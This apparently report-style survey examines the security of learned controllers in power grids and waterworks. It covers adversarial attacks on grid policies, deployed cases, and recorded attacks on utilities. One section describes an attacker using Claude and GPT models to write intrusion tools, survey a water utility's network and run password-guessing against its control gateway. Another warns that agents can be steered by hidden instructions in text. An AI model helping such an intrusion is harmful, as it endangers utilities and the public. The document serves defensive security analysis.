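# Security of Learned Controllers in Energy and Water Systems

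## How energy and water systems are controlled, and what a learned controller changes

Electricity grids, waterworks and wastewater plants run on industrial control systems, which are networks of sensors, small computers and operators' screens that keep voltages, pressures and tank levels within limits. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office IT. People have traditionally written its control rules by hand or derived them from a model of the plant. Designers of a learned controller instead fit its rule to operating data, or have a program find the rule by trial and error in a simulator. Some energy and water operators now let learned controllers choose or recommend settings for pumps, valves, generators and grid switches.

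Conventional control systems can also be attacked, so a useful way to judge whether a learned component makes a plant easier to attack is to compare the same plant with and without it.

### From the sensor to the control room and back

In a town's water system, a sensor in a hilltop storage tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the reading with its setpoint, the target level, and starts a pump at the station below if the level is too low. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard US reference, describes every control loop as a sensor that sends measurements, a controller that computes a response from its algorithm and setpoints, and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) that acts on the physical process.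 NIST's 2026 draft successor, which has the same title, adds water and wastewater systems to its introduction and is open for comment until 30 November 2026.

The control loop between tank and pump can run without an operator. Operators monitor and command many sites through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A server at the control centre polls the field devices at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, then stores and displays the readings. An operator who notices the tank emptying faster than usual can enter a higher setpoint, which the server sends to the PLC so that the pump starts earlier. Similarly, a grid control centre receives current and voltage measurements from a substation and sends it commands to open or close a breaker.

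Control loops also nest, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A learned controller fits naturally as a slow outer loop that sends setpoints or schedules to the PLCs, which continue to run the fast loops.

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels, from the physical process up to office systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

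| Level | What sits there | In the tank example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and remote terminal units, which do similar work at distant sites | PLC at the pumping station | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
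| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Control-centre server and display | Early detection of equipment anomalies |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Records of past levels and flows | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning and billing offices | Language models and agents for office workflow, analysis of plant and office data together |

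Only the level 1 entry has a model controlling equipment directly. Researchers study controllers that schedule all of a town's pumps by themselves, but the table includes no such controller, so the ones they study go beyond what these agencies regard as ordinary use.

### What protects the plant when control fails

Plants have protection that does not depend on the controller being right. An interlock blocks an action under a set condition. For example, a float switch can cut power to a pump when its intake runs dry, whatever the PLC commands. A protective relay measures the current on a line and opens a breaker when the current is dangerous. NIST notes that such devices usually carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state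 when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, so a small waterworks may not have one. Their independence also varies, because some modern designs let them communicate with the ordinary control system. As a last resort, staff can run the plant by hand if they can reach it and still know how.

Most of these layers act only when a threshold is crossed, and much harm can happen without crossing one. A pump schedule that leaves a tank near the bottom of its permitted range just before the morning peak triggers no protection until demand rises. Protection can also disrupt the service it is meant to protect. When a relay opens an overloaded line to save it, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. An attacker who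 can defeat one server can often defeat its identical backup.

### What a learned controller is

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, a program receives an observation (such as the tank levels), picks an action (such as starting a pump) and gets a number, called the reward, which is high when the outcome is good. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training repeats this process many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy's internal parameters to increase the total reward. The finished policy is a function a = π<sub>θ</sub>(s), where s is the observation, a is the action and θ stands for the parameters. It need not contain an explicit rule such as "keep the tank above three metres".

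Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, study learned control of a power grid. Their policies run a simulated network from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for such software. A policy receives the network's layout, generation, demand and the flow on every line, and it can change the output of generators or rearrange the lines. Each substation has two buses, the conductors to which lines attach, and a line can attach to either bus or to neither. Electricity spreads over all the paths open to it, so moving one line changes the flow on others even if generator output stays the same. In the paper's example, one line is out of service and a second carries too much power. The policy moves a third line from one bus to the other, which brings the overloaded line back within its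 thermal limit.

The reward at each step is a constant minus the operating cost, which is the energy lost in the lines plus a charge for changing the generators' output. The reward is zero in a blackout. Learning is appealing here because there are so many choices. A standard test grid with 118 nodes has about 3.88 × 10<sup>76</sup> possible layouts, and an operator has only minutes to respond when a line overheats.

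Pump scheduling has the same structure but runs on a slower timescale. Electricity prices vary by the hour, so pumps can fill a tank when electricity is cheap, provided the tank neither overflows nor runs low. Conventional controllers use rules based on tank levels. In the simulated water network of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a benchmark suite for reinforcement learning, the default rules simply switch pumps according to the current tank level. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained for a utility's network using the utility's records from 2019 to 2023. Every 15 minutes, the policy receives 103 numbers (six tank levels, the time and 96 electricity tariffs) and returns settings for six pump and valve stations. Its reward weights tank limits at 0.7 and energy cost at 0.3.

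Each tank scores plus one inside its permitted band and minus one outside it, and the designers rescale the total to run from zero to one. The tank score has a weight of 0.7 in the reward, so with six tanks, one tank outside its band for one step lowers the reward by 0.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.12. Because the reward penalises breaking a limit but does not prevent it, training may settle on a policy that breaks the limit wherever the gain elsewhere is larger. Over 330 simulated test cases, the policy broke tank limits 1,192 times, 87 per cent fewer than the 9,493 times in the utility's historical operation, and it saved 0.2 per cent on energy. However, this compares simulated runs with real records, and Patel and colleagues report that errors in their simulator accumulate.

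Designers can discourage a controller from breaking operating limits by increasing the penalties. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) penalizes leaving the 3 to 7.2 metre band much more heavily than it rewards staying inside it. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) adds a penalty for switching pumps. The policy can still break a limit despite these penalties, so enforcing the limit requires something outside the policy to block the command.

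Compared with a level rule, a learned policy is hard to read. An engineer can look at the rule and list every condition under which a pump stops. Nobody can read such a list off the parameters of a neural network, so the engineer has to probe it with inputs and watch what comes out. The policy also depends on more data, 103 numbers in place of a tank level or two. (The 96 tariffs presumably arrive in one feed, so this does not mean 103 separate openings for an attacker.)

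### Forecasts, alarms and language models

Optimisation creates as much need for data as learning does. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) schedules pumps with an explicit optimisation method and no learned policy. The method uses forecasts of water demand and electricity prices, and Kley-Holsteg tested it numerically on data from a German supplier. Demand was a dominant factor in the quality of the schedules, while further improving the price forecasts helped comparatively little.

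In this design, the demand forecast also sets the tank's reserve. The tank must always hold enough water to cover the next hour with no inflow, under a pessimistic estimate of demand (the average of the worst 5 per cent of forecast cases). Someone who pushed the forecast down would therefore reduce both the reserve and the pumping. Because a forecasting model can influence how a plant runs without issuing commands, an operator who rejects learned controllers but buys learned forecasts still takes on some of the same risk.

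Anomaly detectors influence control through the operators who respond to them. A detector compares measurements with a learned pattern of normal operation and raises an alarm when the measurements deviate from that pattern. Operators act on the absence of alarms as well as on alarms, so an attacker who prevents an alarm gains time. An attacker who can trigger alarms at will may teach the staff to ignore them, or may cause a shutdown if the plant's designers set the alarm to trigger one.

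Language-model agents are programs that use a model to read and write text and can also call other software. CISA's table places them on the business networks, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. There they influence control indirectly, for example when an engineer relies on a maintenance summary written by an agent. If the operator gives an agent permission to write setpoints, it becomes a controller, even if the product isn't called one.

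### Advice and automatic control

In advisory use, a person decides whether to carry out the software's output, while in closed-loop use the output goes to the equipment automatically. Control engineers and NIST call any loop with feedback "closed", including a plain PLC with a level sensor. For learned controllers, the important distinction is whether a person decides on the output before it reaches the equipment.

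Patel and colleagues designed their system to produce recommendations for the next 24 hours. They also blend the policy's output with settings from similar past situations, partly to keep the advice close to what operators have routinely done. A 24-hour schedule gives operators time to review the advice, but if they accept every recommendation, the system is in effect a closed loop with a short delay. Time is also not enough if the operator's screen shows the same false tank level that misled the policy, because the bad advice will then look sensible. Review protects the plant when the reviewer has another source of information, such as a second sensor or a colleague at the site.

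### Where an attacker can act

The attack surface of a system is the set of all points at which an attacker could influence it. In any automated plant, an attacker may falsify measurements on their way to the controller or alter commands on their way to the pump. An attacker may also act on the physical system itself. Disconnecting a power line, for example, changes the conditions that every controller on the grid has to handle, even if all the data are true. Attackers may also get in through the connections that suppliers use for remote maintenance and updates.

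A learned controller's training data and model files give attackers new targets. An attacker who tampers with the training records or the simulator can shape the policy before anyone installs it, and one who can replace the parameter file can replace the controller. Software that reads text, such as a language-model agent, can also be attacked through that text, because a manual, an email or a log entry may contain hidden instructions. CISA's guidance warns of new attack surfaces, and the US National Security Agency repeated the warning in guidance of October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Both warnings are official judgements and do not measure how much the risk grows.

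Counting only the new points of attack can understate the change, because a learned controller may also make the old ones more useful to an attacker. An engineer can predict how a false level reading will affect a simple rule. Its effect on a learned policy with a hundred inputs may be much larger. It may also be smaller, since a policy that weighs six tank levels together may react less to one false reading than a rule that looks at a single tank. Only experiments or mathematical analysis can determine the size of the effect.

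Experiments of that kind need a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. Pan and colleagues state theirs fully. Their attacker wants to minimize the reward of the grid's controller and can disconnect a line from a given set, at most once in a fixed number of steps. In their white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's internal parameters. Pan and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, but it gives an upper bound on the attacker's strength. In their black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, so it trains a substitute policy and works out the attack on that. Both attackers can practise on the simulated grid, which gives even the black-box attacker a considerable advantage. A result obtained under this threat model therefore applies to a real utility only as far as an attacker could build or steal a comparable simulator.

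### Chance faults and chosen ones

CISA uses "safety" to mean that the plant does not physically harm people or property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. One can fail without the other. A thief who copies the plant's network diagrams breaches security without hurting anyone, and a corroded valve can flood a street without any intruder. Both fail when a false measurement or a forged command leads to physical damage, and this case matters most for controllers.

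A further property, robustness, is the ability to keep working through noise, broken sensors and storms. Power engineers have long tested for one form of it with the N−1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. Confusingly, they call this a security criterion, though it doesn't cover an opponent who can disable several components at a chosen moment.

A robustness test measures a policy's average performance under random faults, while a security test measures the worst performance an attacker can cause. Suppose a grid policy copes with 9,999 of every 10,000 possible combinations of outages. If outages are random and every combination is equally likely, the policy fails once in 10,000 times on average, which an operator might accept. But an attacker who can find and cause one of the remaining combinations can make it fail every time. Pan and colleagues write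 J(θ, θ′) for the total reward that a grid policy with parameters θ can expect against an attacker with parameters θ′. A security test looks for the θ′ that minimizes J, and a secure design has a θ that keeps even that minimum acceptable. Ordinary testing estimates the average well but may never find the minimum, especially on a grid with 10<sup>76</sup> layouts.

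## Where learned controllers are in use

A few companies have published accounts of learned controllers running real equipment, the fullest of which come from process plants, not public utilities. The longest-running case is a chemical plant in Japan. The plant must control valves, liquid levels and heat, as energy and water systems do, though it supplies neither energy nor water. Its engineers have described in some detail how they came to trust the software.

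### Four years on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber and uses a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant to purify butadiene, one of the raw materials. The column needs a steady liquid level, and the company wants to run it on waste heat instead of fresh steam as far as possible. Until 2022, operators balanced these aims by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Two kinds of conventional controller had not fully solved the problem: PID control, which corrects a setting according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, and advanced process control, which typically coordinates several settings using a model of the process.

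Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in the company's production technology department, at a conference run by Yokogawa, the supplier. The team built a simulator from plant data, trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning, and returned to training whenever they could not explain the policy's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, which does for a single plant roughly what SCADA does for many sites. The team then let the policy act without operators entering its recommendations. Rule-based limits constrain the policy, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional operation.

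The first closed-loop test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. According to Sakura, the policy has run for more than four years without a problem traceable to the model.

The claimed gain is 40 per cent less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. According to a footnote to the announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant. People had been turning the valves by hand, with no conventional controller doing the job, so the comparison doesn't show that a learned controller beats a good conventional one. Sakura doesn't claim that it does, and his team deliberately left alone the loops where conventional control already worked.

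Four years without trouble is good evidence that the policy is robust under ordinary conditions. If it sets its valves as often as the operators did (Sakura gives no figure), it has made about 140,000 decisions. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n decisions is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A clean record of that length would therefore make a failure rate above roughly 1 in 47,000 unlikely. The true bound is weaker because conditions on a column change little from one quarter of an hour to the next, so the decisions are not independent. The record also leaves open whether the policy is secure, because the situations in it came from seasons, feedstock and maintenance, presumably not from an opponent searching for the readings that the policy handles worst.

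The software has also changed. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes modifying the model, using ENEOS's data on its behavior, before a further year of operation. Any security test of the earlier version would have needed repeating.

Manual control is a credible fallback here because the operators used to do the job by hand, but it may become less credible with time. CISA lists the loss of skills needed to run equipment without AI as a risk of using AI in plants, and an operator hired at Yokkaichi after 2022 may never have balanced those two valves by hand through a winter.

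### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents directly control the acid gas removal process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from raw natural gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse it.

As in Japan, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before letting them act. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It also connected them to its existing production control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often.

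These figures deserve less weight than the Japanese ones. According to the announcement, the detailed evaluation is still under way, and neither the length of the measurement period nor the baseline is given. The existing safety functions presumably keep the process within its safe range, but the announcement does not describe any limits on the agents' commands within that range.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) carries the same announcement, so it adds no independent confirmation. In it, Yokogawa's president, Kunimasa Shigeno, calls the deployment proof that the company is ready to lead the way to "safe and secure autonomous operations". The announcement describes safety measures but no test against an attacker. It also defines Yokogawa's "autonomous control AI" as having a high level of robustness, but gives no measured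 result to support this.

### Advice to coal-plant operators

The best-documented case in electricity generation is at coal-fired power stations in China, where the software only advises. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system installed at four stations to improve combustion. A boiler burns powdered coal in a stream of air, and how completely the coal burns depends on dozens of valves and dampers. The system condenses readings from more than 800 sensors into 100 to 170 inputs and recommends 30 to 50 settings. Its reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2.

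The developers could not let a policy experiment on a working boiler and had no accurate simulator, so they used offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on past records. They first fitted a neural network to one or two years of operating data to predict how the boiler responds. Then they trained the policy on a mixture of real records and steps simulated by that network. They discarded a simulated step if small random changes to its inputs changed the prediction a lot. They reduced the reward for any remaining simulated step that had few counterparts in the records, to discourage the policy from creating conditions in which the plant had rarely operated.

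Training penalized the policy for breaking safety limits on load, pressure and temperature. R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and C(π) is its expected total penalty, with later steps counting for less in both. The aim of training is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l, where l is a fixed threshold. Like the penalties in pump scheduling, this condition does not rule out an occasional breach, because C is an expected value, estimated from past records and an imperfect simulator. At the plant, the operator and the existing control system provide the protection.

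The protection an operator provides depends partly on how the screen presents recommendations. DeepThermal shows each current setting with the recommended one beneath it, and colours the recommendation red or yellow when the two are far apart. Zhan and colleagues intend the colour as a sign that the operator should adjust the setting. An operator facing up to 50 recommendations, with the large differences highlighted, is somewhat encouraged to comply and has little time to check whether each one is sensible.

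The published gains come from six tests, three at the Nanning station and three at Langfang, each lasting between one and about two hours. Operators followed the recommendations, and the developers compared efficiency with its value at the start of each test. The largest increases ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 per cent. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. Zhan and colleagues estimate that an increase of half a per cent on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

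That saving depends on the gain lasting all year, but the tests lasted an afternoon at most. The reported efficiency is also the maximum reached, which will exceed the average even if efficiency merely fluctuates. The tests had no comparison period in which operators tried equally hard without the software. Randomly assigning weeks with and without the advice would have been much more convincing. According to the paper, industry experts accepted the systems on completion, but it gives no long-run operating results. It dates from 2021, so it can't show whether the stations use DeepThermal today.

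### Grid control rooms and waterworks

The organisations that balance whole grids have been more cautious in public. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as support for its operators. The software forecasts and recommends, and people make the decisions. Much of the paper covers what such techniques can do for grid operators in general, so it is a poor guide to how much ERCOT's own control room uses them. PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, drew lessons from its own trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It concluded that the technology had enormous potential but that realising it would take time. AI has advanced a great deal in the two years since, but better models alone are not enough for a control room to let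 software operate a breaker.

More recent tools for control rooms use language models to handle alarms. A storm can set off more alarms than an operator can read, so a program that sorts them would be valuable. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) offers anyone a free trial of one such tool, aLLarMa. EPRI (2026) says it picks out critical alarms and answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a similar dashboard from a US national laboratory, with a model that runs on the site's own computers. The trial and the presentation are evidence that these tools exist, but not that control rooms rely on them.

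Neither tool, as described, sends commands to the grid. Both could still influence it, as anomaly detectors can, because operators deal first with whatever is at the top of the list. If the software wrongly ranks an alarm as minor, they may respond too late.

Utilities also use language models away from the control room. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a rural US electricity supplier, built a private one called VoltWrite and now sells it as a service to other cooperatives. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, gives the example of field inspectors who connect to it through augmented-reality glasses. A model used this way advises the person standing next to the equipment, so it is closer to physical operation than the usual office assistant.

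In water supply, the pump schedulers by Patel and colleagues and by Kley-Holsteg used data from real utilities, but neither study measured what happened when a waterworks followed the scheduler's output for a season.

### What nobody has counted

Public regulators do not know how much AI their utilities use. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, starting within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Officials called the order one of the first of its kind in the United States. WXXI News mentions AI being used to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, none of which involves directly controlling equipment such as valves. But the commission ordered the reports because it lacked a full picture, so there may be other uses.

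A month later Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Tong knows the utilities use AI, but that the extent is not public. According to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026), the request covers electricity, gas and water, and cites statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. It asks for the level of human oversight of each system and for information about outside suppliers. The answer on oversight would matter most for security because, unlike a list of products, it could show which systems can move equipment without a person's approval.

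Even a conscientious utility may struggle to fill in such a form. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build AI from those that buy products or install field devices, such as smart meters, that contain it. Large utilities can test several tools on their own testbeds. Smaller ones usually buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change anything. Many small utilities also adopted cloud services quickly because they face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues suspect that the same is true of AI. If so, learned software may be spreading fastest at the utilities with the fewest people checking for it. A waterworks that replaces a worn-out PLC could acquire one of the small pre-trained models in CISA's table without deciding to adopt AI.

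An inventory can also overcount learned controllers. CISA's guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models, but it uses "AI" broadly enough to include ladder logic, the ordinary hand-written programming of PLCs. Nearly every waterworks already uses AI in this sense. A useful inventory would record whether a rule was learned from data, what equipment it can affect, and whether its output needs approval.

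Claims about adoption also need to be traced to their sources. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults, which would be closed-loop control of a public grid if the software opened the breakers itself. But they cite a web article by Plexigrid, a company that sells grid software, and they don't say who or what acts on the model's output. This is too little evidence to count as a case of a learned controller in use.

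Suppliers have more reason to announce a success than a trial that a customer abandoned. Yokogawa's claim that ENEOS was the first plant in the world to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control rests on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics in March 2023. Such a search would miss an installation that its owner kept quiet for commercial or security reasons. Security tests are especially likely to stay private, because a published weakness helps attackers until it is fixed. The accounts of Yokkaichi, Fadhili and the Chinese power stations contain no security test results, so it is unclear whether anyone carried out such tests.

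Two of the installations described here, a chemical works and a gas-processing plant, use a learned controller in a closed loop. The Chinese stations supply a public grid, but their operators make the adjustments. None of these cases therefore involves a learned controller running a public grid or public water supply in a closed loop. They are only the published cases from a handful of countries, and the first New York filings, due in November 2026, could change this finding.

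## What recorded attacks on energy and water systems show

None of the companies running the learned controllers described above has published a security test, so the nearest evidence about attackers comes from attacks on conventionally controlled plants. Over the past decade, intruders have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, overflowed a water tank and locked waterworks staff out of their pumps. Experiments on attacking learned controllers have to assume that the attacker already has some access, such as the ability to falsify a measurement, and investigators' reports on real attacks provide a check on whether attackers gain such access.

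### Power grids in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had entered the office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected the passwords that staff used to reach the control system remotely. During the attack, they opened substation breakers through the operators' own software. They also overwrote the software in the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers again. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

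A year later, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by targeting a single transmission substation. ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed the malware and named it Industroyer, found that it could use the grid's own communication protocols to send commands to breakers without a person at the controls. It also had a component meant to disable protective relays. In October 2022, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation while missiles were striking the country's infrastructure. Mandiant, the US company that investigated, found that the intruders used a command feature built into the substation's SCADA software.

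In all three cases, the equipment received valid commands and carried them out. The attackers could choose the commands themselves, so they did not need to cause a controller to choose harmful ones.

The attack on Poland in December 2025 reached more sites but caused less disruption. According to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, intruders got into more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant, in many cases through internet-facing security devices that required only a password. They damaged controllers at substations serving the farms, which cut communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers. The New Indian Express' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* reports that Britain and EU states blame Russia's FSB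 security service, and that 500,000 people could have lost electricity had the attack succeeded. CERT Polska gives a similar number for the plant's heating customers, so the figure may refer to the loss of heat, not electricity.

### Factory passwords at waterworks

The attacks on water systems needed much less skill. In November 2023, attackers took over a PLC at a pumping station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Staff switched the station to manual control, and the water supply continued. The PLC was made by the Israeli company Unitronics, and many owners of the same product line had connected their devices to the internet with the factory password or none. In January 2024, someone logged in remotely to the operators' interface in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff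 switched to manual control.

Aliquippa was one of many victims of the campaign. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices. The agencies attribute the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attackers replaced the devices' valid control programs with their own, and investigators were still finding the malicious code in 2026.

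### The campaign of 2026

The FBI and its partners published the same advisory in April 2026 to warn of a new campaign, which had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. When they updated it on 22 July, the known targets had grown from one manufacturer's devices to those of at least three manufacturers. The agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group is responsible. The group found internet-connected PLCs without adequate protection and accessed them with the manufacturers' own programming software.

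The group's next actions are the most important public evidence for anyone considering a learned controller. It copied the PLCs' project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, to its own servers. It then altered or deleted parts of the programs and falsified data on operators' screens. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the logic for downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but does not say how far any process moved outside its limits.

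In the last week of July, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Nate George, the mayor of Braham, told The Bond Buyer that they got in through two internet ports used by various water systems in the state. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers changed each programmable logic controller's network address, which cut it off from the control centre, and set a new password, which stopped staff from logging in to fix it. At least one organisation also found altered control programs, after noticing that the logic differed across several sites.

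Some utilities lost pressure and some had flooding. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA (2026) says the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It also warns that some exposed connections ran through undocumented cellular modems that contractors or suppliers had installed. Even a well-run utility might therefore not know it was exposed.

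The FBI found that the damage depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. In Braham, Minnesota, public works staff noticed that the well feeding the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It took the devices off the cellular network and ran the sites by hand until it resolved the breach.

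Nobody in Braham lost water. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits the town's water tower, which usually holds enough for two days. A pump scheduler, learned or not, may keep much less in reserve. A tank at the one-hour minimum in Kley-Holsteg's design could run dry before even a crew as quick as Braham's restarted the plant. A scheduler might seldom let the tank get that low, but an operator should base the reserve on how long recovery from an attack takes as well as on forecast uncertainty.

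Electricity systems leave less time to respond to an attack. A cyberattack that became public in August shut down a small British power plant for four days. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* quotes Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, who says that at plants of this type, which start up when demand peaks, "things happen fast, there is no buffer". The British government says the wider energy system was never at risk.

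### AI as the attacker's tool

In the best-documented case involving AI, the attacker used it against a water utility that, as far as published accounts show, had no learned controller. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large quantities of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's working files. One of the victims was the Monterrey metropolitan area's water and drainage utility, and Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that part of the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what it found in more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

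The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan steps, write tools and revise them when they failed. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and write up results in Spanish. The largest program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next. It used only publicly known techniques. Another program, for controlling the compromised machines, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days.

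In January 2026, the attacker had Claude survey the utility's office network, which was already compromised. The survey found a server running a gateway that passes data between the plant and the office and offers monitoring and control through a web page. Although nobody had told the model anything about industrial systems, its output identified the server as a route towards the plant's controls and rated it a valuable target. A single password protected the page. Claude went through the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords from factory defaults and details of the utility, and ran an automated guessing attack. None of the guesses worked, and Dragos saw no further sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

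The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Without AI, such a person might have copied the customer records and left. The model identified the gateway and described its importance within hours of the attacker entering the network, which Dragos says normally takes much longer. That comparison is based on the investigators' experience, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI.

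Dragos concludes that the models supplied no new techniques against industrial equipment. It also expects defences that only keep intruders out to become less effective as AI improves, and says utilities therefore need monitoring inside the plant network as well. Dragos sells such monitoring, and in the one case it describes, an adequate password kept the attacker out. Its judgement about new techniques applies to the models of early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacker used GPT-4.1, which was no longer new by then, to analyse and summarise stolen material. OpenAI has banned the accounts.

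US agencies have since reported attackers using AI closer to the equipment. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with four other agencies on 19 August, describes attackers who find exposed Siemens PLCs through internet scanning services and connect to them with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and program. Weak or missing passwords are again one way the attackers gain access. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly surveying targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. They name no attacker and report no physical effect, and the consequences they list are ones that such access could cause.

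The NSA and its partners say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. This is compatible with Dragos's finding that the techniques are old, because a faster way to use known weaknesses lets more people attack more plants. Measuring how much faster requires controlled experiments on AI agents and industrial controllers, since a case report has no baseline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to scale up existing methods more than it uncovers new vulnerabilities, according to The New Indian Express. However, the same article reports that AI had just helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70 per cent of the world's websites, so AI may soon uncover more new vulnerabilities than the centre expects.

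AI's role in attacks is easily overstated. Horne, the centre's head, said that a recent wave of attacks on supermarket refrigerators in France exploited old equipment, direct internet connections and default passwords, and that AI played no part. The Iranian-affiliated campaign altered more control logic than any AI-assisted attack recorded in this report, and the advisory on it describes no use of AI either.

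### AI as the target

No published account of these incidents describes an attack on a learned controller. The attackers targeted breakers, PLCs, operators' screens, passwords and office computers. In press reports, an "AI attack" on a utility means that the attacker used AI, as at Monterrey.

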